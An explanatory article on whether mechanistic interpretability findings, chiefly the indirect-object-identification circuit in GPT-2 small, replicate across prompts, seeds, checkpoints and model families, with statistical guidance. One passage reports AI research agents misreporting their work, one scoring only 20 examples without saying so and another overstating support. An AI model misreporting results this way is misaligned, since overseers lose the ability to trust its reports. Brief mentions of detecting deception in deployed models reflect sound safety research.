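# Testing whether interpretability findings replicate and generalise: prompts, templates, random seeds, checkpoints and model families

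## What an interpretability finding is, and what it means to replicate one

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. No one writes the rules that a large language model follows. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its predictions are good, and its developers mostly cannot say why the resulting system works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the reasons inside the network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) likens this work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

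An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside a model, such as that certain components carry out a task or that a certain direction encodes a concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists what people hope to do with such claims, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and predicting how a model will act in untested situations. Those uses require the claims to hold well beyond the usual evidence, which comes from one model, one set of prompts and one run of one method.

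### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. At each position in the text the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. The update is a plain sum:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

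Because each layer only adds to the stream, a researcher can isolate what one component contributed and swap in something else.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives that position and each earlier one an attention weight, and the weights sum to one. The head reads mostly from the positions with high weights and writes the result into the residual stream. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. "Head 9.6" means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

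### What each method can support

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes an input. If the probe works on new inputs, that supports the claim that the property can be read from those activations. This result doesn't show that the model uses the property, because probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, as Sharkey and colleagues stress.

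Activation patching tests whether a component has a causal effect on the model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in some chosen respect, then repeats the first run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the second, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the output shifts a lot, the component matters for the difference between those two inputs. The result can change if the researcher chooses a different second input.

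Researchers use many such measurements to propose a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out a given task. They usually test the circuit for faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when they switch off the information flowing through the rest of the model.

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If the behaviour changes as intended, the result supports a claim about the effect of adding the vector at that strength. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on the same direction when the vector is not added.

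A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They use it to support the claim that the activations break down well into these features, and that a given feature is active on a certain kind of input. The SAE has its own random initialisation and training data, so a finding that uses one depends on two trained networks.

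### The running example: indirect object identification

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain, from end to end, how GPT-2 small performs one simple task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The researchers proposed that the model does the equivalent of three steps: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

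They made their prompts from 15 sentence templates, each in two name orders, and filled the slots at random from 100 English first names and a short list of common places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. This comparison ignores any other word that scored above both names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

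To find the circuit, the researchers worked backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes what one head sends directly to a chosen target while every other head keeps its original value. The replacement activations came from prompts that used the same templates with three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about who was mentioned twice. Three late heads raised the correct name's score. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those three, and for the earlier heads that influence those in turn. The resulting circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes.

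| Class | Heads | Role in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a name to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name-copying heads away from the repeated name |
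| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push the right name down |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are off |

(The abstract on the ICLR conference page for *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads, so anyone comparing head sets should say which version they took.)

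Wang and colleagues patched in activations from altered sentences and found that the S-Inhibition Heads pass on both which name to avoid and which position to avoid, with position having more than twice as much effect. Inverting both signals took the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. If the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. In such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% originally. An extra mention of John alone did not cause a similar increase.

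The overall tests gave mixed results. When only the circuit responded to the names, the logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original. But a much smaller circuit, with no Backup or Negative heads, scored about as well, so the faithfulness test could not be used to choose between them. This is because the model has redundant heads. When the researchers switched off all three Name Movers in the full model, the logit difference dropped only 5%, because other heads compensated. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when a search procedure picked sets to break the match, the gap reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. The smaller circuit did about equally badly under that search.

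All of this concerned a single trained network. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found another small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, though some did not attend to the two names. They still expected the phenomena to appear more widely, and compared their study to work on model organisms in biology.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation tests

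That comparison mixes two aims that *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes. One is to describe a single model instance, meaning one trained network with its own architecture, initial weights and training data. The other is to learn something about networks nobody has examined. A list of heads is enough for the first aim but useless for the second as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and nothing in training pushes head 9.6 in two different networks towards the same function. A general claim has to name something that can recur across networks, such as a head's role.

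Researchers have often described a finding without testing whether it holds elsewhere. *Position* (2026) points out that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 small, we typically don't know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in the same model trained from another random seed, or at earlier training steps. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) similarly complain in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually analyse a circuit only in the prompt format they used to find it.

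The vocabulary for checking such things is a mess. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) describes definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in machine learning that diverge widely, some to the point of being opposites. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, sort studies by whether the data and the analysis are the same as before or different, which gives four terms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) has three, and the usage here stays close to it:

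- **Reproduction** repeats the analysis with the same data and the same code. For the IOI finding, that means running the published code on the published prompts and getting 3.56 and 87% again.
- **Replication** tests the same claim with fresh data or a fresh run. A researcher might draw new names for the 15 templates, or repeat the search for the circuit from the beginning.
- A **generalisation test** deliberately changes a condition, such as the sentence frames or the model, to find out whether the claim still holds.

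Whether a study is a replication or a generalisation test sometimes depends on the claim. Retraining GPT-2 small from another seed tests generalisation if the claim is about the model OpenAI released. It is a replication if the claim is about what the training recipe produces, because the retrained model is then a second sample from that recipe.

Reproduction provides the weakest evidence, because an undetected error in the code gives the same wrong number twice, as the National Academies note, but it still catches many problems. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that reruns interpretability projects and goes through a checklist. Of 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers, over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check. This figure overstates how often the science was wrong, because redundant code or a notebook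 that would not open also counted as a failure. Some of the faults did change results, however. One research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent's code had scored only the first 20 examples, a limit omitted from its report. In another project, an agent repeating the IOI study concluded that its evidence strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

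The National Academies warn that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct, and that a single failure does not conclusively refute it, because the second study may have differed in something that nobody thought to control. A replication can also succeed in part. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested a published result about how a language model plans a word ahead when it writes verse, using openly available models. The original study did not report how strongly the model was steered, so the new experimenters had to work that out themselves. Their interventions produced a curve of the same shape as the published one, but their probes never found the planned-word features that the original places at the line break. The paper concludes that reproducing the curve does not amount to reproducing the circuit.

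### The levels of variation

Below reproduction, where nothing changes, a finding can face seven kinds of change.

| Level | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Data sample and method settings | Which prompts the researcher draws from the same templates; choices within the method, such as how to switch a component off | Model instance, templates, task |
| Wording | The templates or the phrasing | Model instance, task, topic, method |
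| Topic | The subject matter or setting of the inputs | Model instance, method, the concept or behaviour in the claim |
| Seed | The random choices of a training run, such as initial weights and data order, for the model or for an SAE | Architecture, size, training data, test prompts |
| Checkpoint | The training step of the saved copy, or later fine-tuning | Architecture, size, the original training run |
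| Size | The number of layers and heads, and the width of the residual stream | Model family, broad training recipe, test prompts |
| Family | Developer, architecture, training data and recipe | The task and the claim |

The order roughly follows the amount of work involved. Drawing new prompts takes minutes and writing new templates perhaps an afternoon, while a new topic may need newly labelled data. A new seed requires a new training run unless the developer has already done one. Researchers usually use Pythia, a suite of open models, for this. The set that Trott used has nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Testing saved checkpoints takes little work if the developer has released them, but is impossible if none exist. Attention head numbers don't carry over to a model of another size or family, so researchers have to search for the components again, and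 may first need a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the new model.

A pass at a later level does not imply a pass at an earlier one. If a researcher runs the 15 IOI templates on a model from another family and finds heads that copy the unrepeated name, both results still depend on the same templates. Paraphrased prompts can yield a markedly different circuit even in one model, a problem that motivates *Certified Circuits* (2026). The new result also does not show that GPT-2 small would develop its Name Movers in layers 9 and 10 if retrained, since retrained models can place the same function elsewhere, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) reports for another task in small Pythia models. The claim that some head copies the name could pass every level in the table even if the list of 26 heads fails the first.

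## Writing down the claim and deciding what must stay the same

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that three heads are enough in the same network. The two results are compatible because the studies used different tests. Wang and colleagues looked for every head that contributes, from those that detect the repeated name to those that write the answer. He, Wu and colleagues used pairs of prompts that differ in which name is repeated. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last token, when copied from one prompt into the other, make the model switch to the first prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. That set can leave out heads that detect the repetition earlier in the sentence.

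"The IOI circuit" is ambiguous even within one network. Researchers can't say whether a second network has "the same circuit" until they choose a criterion for sameness.

### Why head numbers do not carry over

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* illustrates the problem with an imaginary finding. A researcher discovers that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, which has six layers of four heads each, track which adjectives belong to which noun. Would the same two heads do this if someone retrained the model from another seed?

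There is no reason to expect a head to keep the same number within its layer across random seeds. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and the order of addition does not matter, so swapping all the weights of heads 1 and 3 in a layer would leave the model's outputs unchanged. The order of the layers does matter, because a head can only use the outputs of earlier layers.

The same arithmetic applies to the IOI circuit. Suppose a retrained GPT-2 small also developed two Name Mover Heads in layer 9 and one in layer 10. With 12 heads per layer, there are 66 × 12 = 792 equally likely ways to number them, so the retrained model would reproduce the list "9.6, 9.9, 10.0" about once in 792 attempts. Failing to reproduce the list would therefore give no evidence about whether the mechanism recurs.

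### Five axes of correspondence

Trott proposes five respects in which circuits in two models might match, which he calls axes of correspondence. He borrows the idea from neuroscience, where no two brains are identical and researchers compare cells by their function, connections or development. For the Name Mover Heads, the axes give claims such as these:

| Axis | Sample claim | Result that would refute it |
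|---|---|---|
| Function | Every GPT-2 size has a head that attends to the unrepeated name and copies it to the output | In one size, no head passes both an attention test and a copying test |
| Position (absolute) | The Name Movers are in layers 9 and 10 | The heads that pass those tests are in other layers |
| Position (relative) | The Name Movers are in the last third of the layers | One of them is earlier |
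| Development | The Name Movers appear before the model has read 10 billion tokens | In the saved checkpoints, no head passes until later |
| Relation | Heads in earlier layers steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name | Path patching from earlier heads into the Name Movers leaves their attention unchanged |
| Configuration | The Name Movers' weights occupy the same region of weight space | After someone aligns the two networks, the weights are no more alike than those of random heads |

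Trott argues that a finding must at least replicate in function, and that the other axes are extra evidence. In practice, the other axes depend on function. To ask which layers the Name Movers occupy in GPT-2 medium, a researcher must first find them by testing what each head does, because head numbers don't identify them.

Wang and colleagues had such a test for Name Movers. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first feed-forward layer, passed it through the matrix that determines what a head writes, and checked whether that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. The success rate over 1,000 samples, which they called the copy score, was above 95% for all three Name Movers and below 20% for an average head. That gap is wide enough to make the test usable in a network nobody has examined. The Backup Name Mover Heads are harder to define. Wang and colleagues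 picked those eight because they had the most influence on the output once the Name Movers were turned off. With the Name Movers on, only four of the eight closely resembled them, and one mostly attended to the wrong name and copied it. The original eight therefore don't share an ordinary behaviour that someone could search for in another model.

Attention patterns alone can also be misleading, because heads with the same pattern can do different things. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and usually helps the model predict that token again. In the IOI circuit, heads with this pattern instead pass on the position of the repeated name. Trott measured attention patterns in retrained Pythia models, so, as he acknowledges, his measurements identify candidate heads but don't show what those heads do.

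Claims about position need a stated tolerance. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) studies GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and lists 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 among the heads that copy the answer to the output. The absolute claim about layers 9 and 10 therefore fails. The relative claim in the table also fails, though barely, because even counting from zero, layer 15 is the sixteenth layer and the last third starts at the seventeenth. A claim about "the second half of the layers" would have passed for all five heads.

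Some claims are impossible to test on the original model. For example, OpenAI released only the finished weights of GPT-2, so nobody can check when its Name Mover heads appeared during training. For models with saved checkpoints, Trott cites several studies in which specialised circuits begin to form after 2 to 10 billion tokens.

Configuration is the least explored axis. The order of internal dimensions, like the order of heads, is arbitrary in each independently trained network, so weights can't be compared entry by entry. One alternative is to measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, used this idea to build a test that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They made variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit,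 which should leave the mechanism intact. Then they checked whether a model's activations were closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. Their score is 1 if each is closer half the time and 0 if the model's own variants are always closer.

On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies cited by Sun and Toneva, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different, consistent one across Pythia sizes. It is less clear what score should count as "the same". On a toy task with hand-built networks, four algorithms that sort a list in different ways averaged 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with algorithms that count instead. An intermediate score might therefore mean that two algorithms are related but not the same, and a researcher who hasn't chosen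 a cut-off beforehand can call it a match or a mismatch.

Matches on several axes are stronger evidence that a finding generalises than a match on function alone. Trott's best example is the induction head. Researchers have found it in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and always paired with a head that attends to the previous token.

### Three claims and their pass criteria

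The IOI finding can support claims of very different strength. The table gives three, each with a pass criterion. The thresholds are illustrative, and another researcher could defend different ones, provided they chose them before running the test.

| Claim | What must stay the same | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| These 26 heads carry out IOI in GPT-2 small | The head numbers and the recipe for making prompts | On new prompts, the circuit alone keeps at least 80% of the logit difference. When the researcher removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, the two differ by at most 20% of the original logit difference, even for sets found by a search for the worst case |
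| Models in the GPT-2 family perform IOI with heads in these roles | The definition of each role and the test for it | In every size, at least one head has a copy score above 90%, attends more to the right name than the wrong one, and raises the logit difference directly. Patching some group of earlier heads shifts its attention towards the repeated name |
| Language models perform IOI by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other | The three steps | In every family on a list written beforehand, swapping the internal signal for which name is repeated makes the model prefer the other name on at least 90% of prompts. The same search and swap do far worse in a randomly initialised copy |

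Wang and colleagues' results would fail the first criterion. The circuit's 87% meets the 80% threshold, but the gap of 3.09 from their worst-case search is far above the limit, which works out to 0.71. A researcher who had committed only to the 80% threshold would call the same results a success.

The claim that the circuit *is* these 26 heads also has two parts, which need very different amounts of testing. A single working example can show that the heads suffice, but showing that no smaller set would do requires ruling out every smaller set. He and colleagues measured the difference using larger models and their own last-token test. Showing that some small set of heads suffices took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions. Ruling out every individual head took about 1,000, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000. Most researchers have the compute to test the first part thoroughly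 but not the second, so they should claim only that the heads suffice.

The wording "at least one head" matters in the second claim. Wang and colleagues' preliminary result on GPT-2 medium would refute the stronger claim that every head with a direct effect on the output is a Name Mover, but it does not refute the weaker one. Someone who wrote the criterion after seeing this result could choose the wording that gave the answer they wanted.

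The third claim names no components, so it needs a different kind of safeguard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a brain scan appeared to detect social emotion in a dead fish. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test findings against explicit alternatives. The random copy in the table is one such alternative, and a rival algorithm is another. For example, a model could count how often each name occurs and output the rarer one. On ordinary IOI prompts, this gives the same answers as discarding the repeated name. But if a prompt mentions John three times and Mary twice, counting still gives Mary, while discarding every repeated name leaves no name to output.

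Writing the criterion down first also guards against luck. When a researcher tries many sets of heads, one may clear the threshold by chance on the prompts tested. In GPT-2 models, He and colleagues measured how often this happens. They scored every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepted the claim if any set cleared the threshold. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this procedure accepted the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

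Their alternative resembles registering a clinical trial. For seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, they recorded the claim, threshold, candidate heads and expected number of interventions before the first live test. They then tested on fresh prompts, using a stopping rule with at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim. Of 223 claims, 220 passed, and the number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of those. This is good evidence that researchers can register such claims in practice. The tests cover only whether a set of heads can carry the answer, so a claim about the heads' roles would need extra tests.

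Thresholds can also make results appear to disagree when they differ only slightly. He et al. examined five copies of GPT-2 small that other researchers had trained from different seeds. At a 90% threshold, every copy needed two heads. At 95%, some needed two and others three, and in one copy the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A study should therefore report how far each result was from the threshold as well as whether it passed.

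### When two different circuits both pass

Even when the criterion is fixed, several circuits in one network can meet it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability, after the statistical term for a quantity that the data cannot determine. They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same goal and kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

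They demonstrated it on a network small enough to check exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

First they ran every possible sub-network on its own. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly, and on average there were about 536 consistent interpretations of what each one's neurons did. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that tracked each algorithm's intermediate steps. They counted a match as perfect if altering those neurons always had the effect the algorithm implied. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so by the field's usual criteria the network was running both algorithms.

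The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one candidate.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so a perfect score rules out few alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic tasks at once, the networks had fewer valid explanations, up to about four tasks, which suggests that more demanding training reduces the problem. They also concede that the problem may be smaller in large models, but ask for someone to show why.

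In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but connections found with one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also built a task in which small models used two mechanisms, and the same tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests simply missed separate mechanisms in the Pythia models.

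*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) starts from the same premise as Méloux and colleagues but reports that its differing circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of reported groups of neurons in models from three families, and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Circuits in language models therefore seem to be non-unique to an extent that varies by case, and a researcher can't assume that two different circuits are interchangeable.

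Non-identifiability affects how to read a failed replication. If a second study of GPT-2 small finds different heads, the first thing to check is whether both studies used the same criterion. If they did, each circuit should be put through the other study's test on the same new prompts. If both pass, neither study necessarily made a mistake, but any claim that the first circuit was the only one is false. If one fails, the two findings really do conflict. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) also distinguishes non-identifiability from sampling noise. Non-identifiability would persist with unlimited data, whereas some of the circuit instability measured in that paper might shrink with more prompts or better estimates.

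Whether uniqueness matters depends on the researcher's goal. If the goal is to predict or control a model, any circuit that makes this possible may be enough, but finding out which algorithm the model runs requires a test on which the candidates differ.

### Is it worth comparing models at all?

Trott considers the objection that interpretability researchers might aim only to describe individual models. He grants that generalisation across models would then not matter, but replies that researchers want general knowledge and that their work would be much easier if mechanisms recurred across models. Otherwise they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

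This is a fair description of the field, but it doesn't show that every study must share the aim. A team checking one deployed model for signs of deception has good reason to care only about that model, and it can skip tests on other seeds and model families. But a claim about a single model still has to generalise across inputs, because the detector will be run on wording and topics that were absent from the team's prompts. It usually has to generalise across checkpoints too, because the model's developers will probably fine-tune it again.

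The other objection is that automated methods will soon find circuits so easily that researchers can rerun them on each new model. Trott answers that a theory of which models share mechanisms would itself be a mark of scientific progress, and that researchers would need a common vocabulary to make sense of so many separate results. Both are reasonable arguments for having a theory, but a safety team that only needs an answer about its newest model could accept them and still prefer to rerun the search.

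This objection has some force, because the audits by He and colleagues searched each of seven models afresh, without assuming that any head would be in the same place as in another model. But rerunning a method is useful only if the method is reliable, and its reliability is itself a claim about many models. If a search can return any one of several valid circuits, or a plausible circuit from random weights, the circuit it finds in a new model may reveal little about what changed. A team comparing this year's model with last year's still has to decide what would count as the same mechanism.

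## Choosing how many templates, seeds and models to test

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit difference on the IOI task over 100,000 prompts, but these came from only 15 templates and were all run on one network, GPT-2 small. The average is extremely precise for those templates in that network, but a much rougher estimate for sentences with other structures. It gives no information about how the result would vary if someone retrained the network.

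The unit of replication is whatever a researcher must sample again to get a fresh test of the claim. For a claim about wording, the unit is the template, so a thousand prompts from one template are one test. If the claim is about what a training recipe produces, the unit is the trained network, and one network provides one test however many prompts it is given. Bootstrapping the prompts does not increase the number of tests, because it never produces a new template or network.

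### The argument in psychology

Herbert Clark made this point about psychology in 1973, in "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy". Suppose a psychologist has 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, finds that they read the nouns faster, and uses a statistical test to check whether the difference would recur with 50 other people. The test doesn't show whether the difference would recur with other words, and a few unusually easy nouns could have produced the whole result. The psychologist has treated people as a random effect, meaning a sample from a larger population, and words as a fixed effect, meaning that the conclusion covers only the words in the study. The fallacy is to then make a claim about nouns and verbs in general.

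The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to see how often different tests report an effect when there is none. In extreme cases, two common tests did so at least ten times as often as intended, which at the usual 5% threshold means a false positive in at least half of such experiments.

Yarkoni (2020), in *The Generalizability Crisis*, argues that psychologists still make this mistake. They routinely treat people as random effects but seldom do so for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over them. Interpretability researchers are often worse off, because psychologists at least sample many people, whereas a typical circuit comes from one network.

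Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, replied that researchers had misunderstood the problem in some ways. According to Schuurman's (2011) seminar slides, they argued that the bias is much smaller if experimenters match the words across conditions or use each word in every condition. Interpretability researchers can usually do the latter by running the circuit and the full model on the same prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, similarly recommends comparing two models by averaging the differences in their scores on each question. Any advantage that an easy template gives both equally then cancels out. But pairing does not help when the effect itself varies between templates. If a circuit keeps 95% of the logit difference on one template and 40% on another, the number of templates still limits what the researcher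 can conclude.

### The design effect

The cost of reusing templates follows from a short calculation. Suppose each prompt's score is the sum of an overall mean, a deviation that all prompts from its template share, and a deviation of its own. Let b be the variance of the template deviations and w the variance of the prompt deviations. The correlation between two prompts from the same template is then

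ρ = b / (b + w)

Medical researchers use this definition for patients of the same clinic, as in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*. If ρ is 0, scores for prompts from one template are no more alike than scores for prompts from different templates. If ρ is 1, all prompts from the same template give the same score.

Now take k templates with m prompts each and average all the scores. The template deviations average out over k templates, and the prompt deviations over all km prompts:

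variance of the average = b/k + w/(km)

Extra prompts per template shrink only the second term. Write σ² for the total variance b + w, so that b = ρσ² and w = (1 − ρ)σ². The formula becomes

variance of the average = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance that km independent prompts would give. The factor in brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective number of observations. With 1,000 prompts, the results are:

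| Templates | Prompts per template | Design effect at ρ = 0.5 | Effective observations at ρ = 0.5 | Effective observations at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 50.5 | 20 | 92 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 | 526 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

k templates give at most k/ρ effective observations, however many prompts a researcher draws. At ρ = 0.5, the 15 IOI templates give at most 30, a limit that neither 10,000 nor 100,000 prompts can exceed. The first row of the table is also too optimistic, because a researcher with a single template cannot estimate b and therefore cannot know ρ.

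With 30 observations, a researcher can reliably detect only large differences. In an example by Miller, the difference between two models' scores on a question has a variance of 1/9. The researcher then needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 3 percentage points at the 5% significance level. By the same formula, with 30 questions the gap would have to be about 17 points for the researcher to have the same chance of detecting it.

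All of this depends on ρ, which researchers have to estimate from pilot data. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* notes that published values for patients vary, possibly because the populations and settings differ. Values for language models also vary between benchmarks. Miller reports standard errors for three benchmarks, with and without an adjustment for related questions. Dividing the adjusted error by the unadjusted one and squaring the result gives the design effect. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* gives the formula for recovering ρ from it: ρ = (design effect − 1)/(m − 1). If each group of questions is about the same size, ρ is roughly 0.5 for the reading test DROP, 0.3 for MGSM, which has the same maths questions in ten languages, and 0.1 for RACE-H, another reading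 test. A study using DROP but planned with the RACE-H value would be far less precise than expected.

A pilot might use 20 templates with 20 prompts each. The average variance within a template estimates w. The variance of the 20 template averages estimates b + w/20, because some prompt noise remains in each average. If these two variances are 1.0 and 0.55, then b is 0.50 and ρ is about 0.33. An estimate of ρ from 20 templates is rough, so planning with a somewhat higher value is safer. The researcher should also estimate ρ separately for each measure, because the logit difference may vary between templates much more than the share of correct answers.

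### Clustered standard errors and mixed-effects models

After the experiment, the error bars also have to reflect the grouping. A clustered standard error does this without a separate estimate of ρ. For n prompts in total,

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over templates of (sum of deviations within the template)² )

where a deviation is a prompt's score minus the overall average. If the prompts from a template all tend to score high or all tend to score low, their deviations add up and the error bar grows. If they are independent, the deviations mostly cancel and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. On DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points and an ordinary one of 0.44. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered errors from a table with one row per test item, so the main requirement is to save each prompt's score along with its template.

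Clustered errors are unreliable when there are few clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. Ordinary and clustered intervals both contained it too rarely. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster contained it about as often as they should at every sample size. This model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same distributions it assumed, but it still generally did no worse than the usual intervals when those distributions were changed. A clustered error bar based on only 15 templates is therefore probably still too narrow.

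When a study varies both templates and seeds, a mixed-effects model can estimate the two sources of variation together:

score = overall mean + template effect + seed effect + remaining variation

The researcher tests the network trained from each seed on every template, and the software estimates how much variance each term in the statistical model contributes. The uncertainty of the overall mean reflects the number of templates and seeds as well as the number of prompts. Adding a term for each combination of template and seed allows for templates that fail in only some networks.

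A mixed-effects model can also include a fixed effect, such as model size. Trott did this for attention to the previous token in Pythia, with seed as the random effect, and found that its peak level rose with model size. His 36 networks came in only four sizes, all from one family, so four is the more relevant number for a claim about size. A mixed-effects model also cannot make up for too small a sample. With two seeds, for example, its estimate of the variance between seeds is close to worthless.

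### What a few successful seeds can show

Researchers often have only a handful of retrained networks and a yes-or-no result for each. Suppose a finding passes in all n of them. Let p be the share of all possible retrainings in which it would pass. If the seeds are independent draws, the chance of n passes in a row is pⁿ. A low p makes such a run unlikely, and the one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p at which its chance is exactly 5%:

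pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Result | Lower bound on the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

Claiming that a finding holds in most cases takes at least five straight passes, because four give a lower bound of only 47%. He and colleagues found two heads to be enough in five retrained copies of GPT-2 small. If those copies are random draws, the same would hold in at least 55% of retrainings. The true share may well be 100%, but five networks are too few to establish that. One failure in nine tests lowers the bound from 72% to 57%.

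Bowyer and colleagues point out that the usual error bar for a proportion shrinks to zero when every trial succeeds, so five passes out of five would appear to prove a pass rate of exactly 100%. The bound above comes from the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which they consider too cautious. Their Bayesian alternative starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely, and would raise the bound for 5 of 5 from 55% to 61%. This difference is small compared with the effect of testing more seeds.

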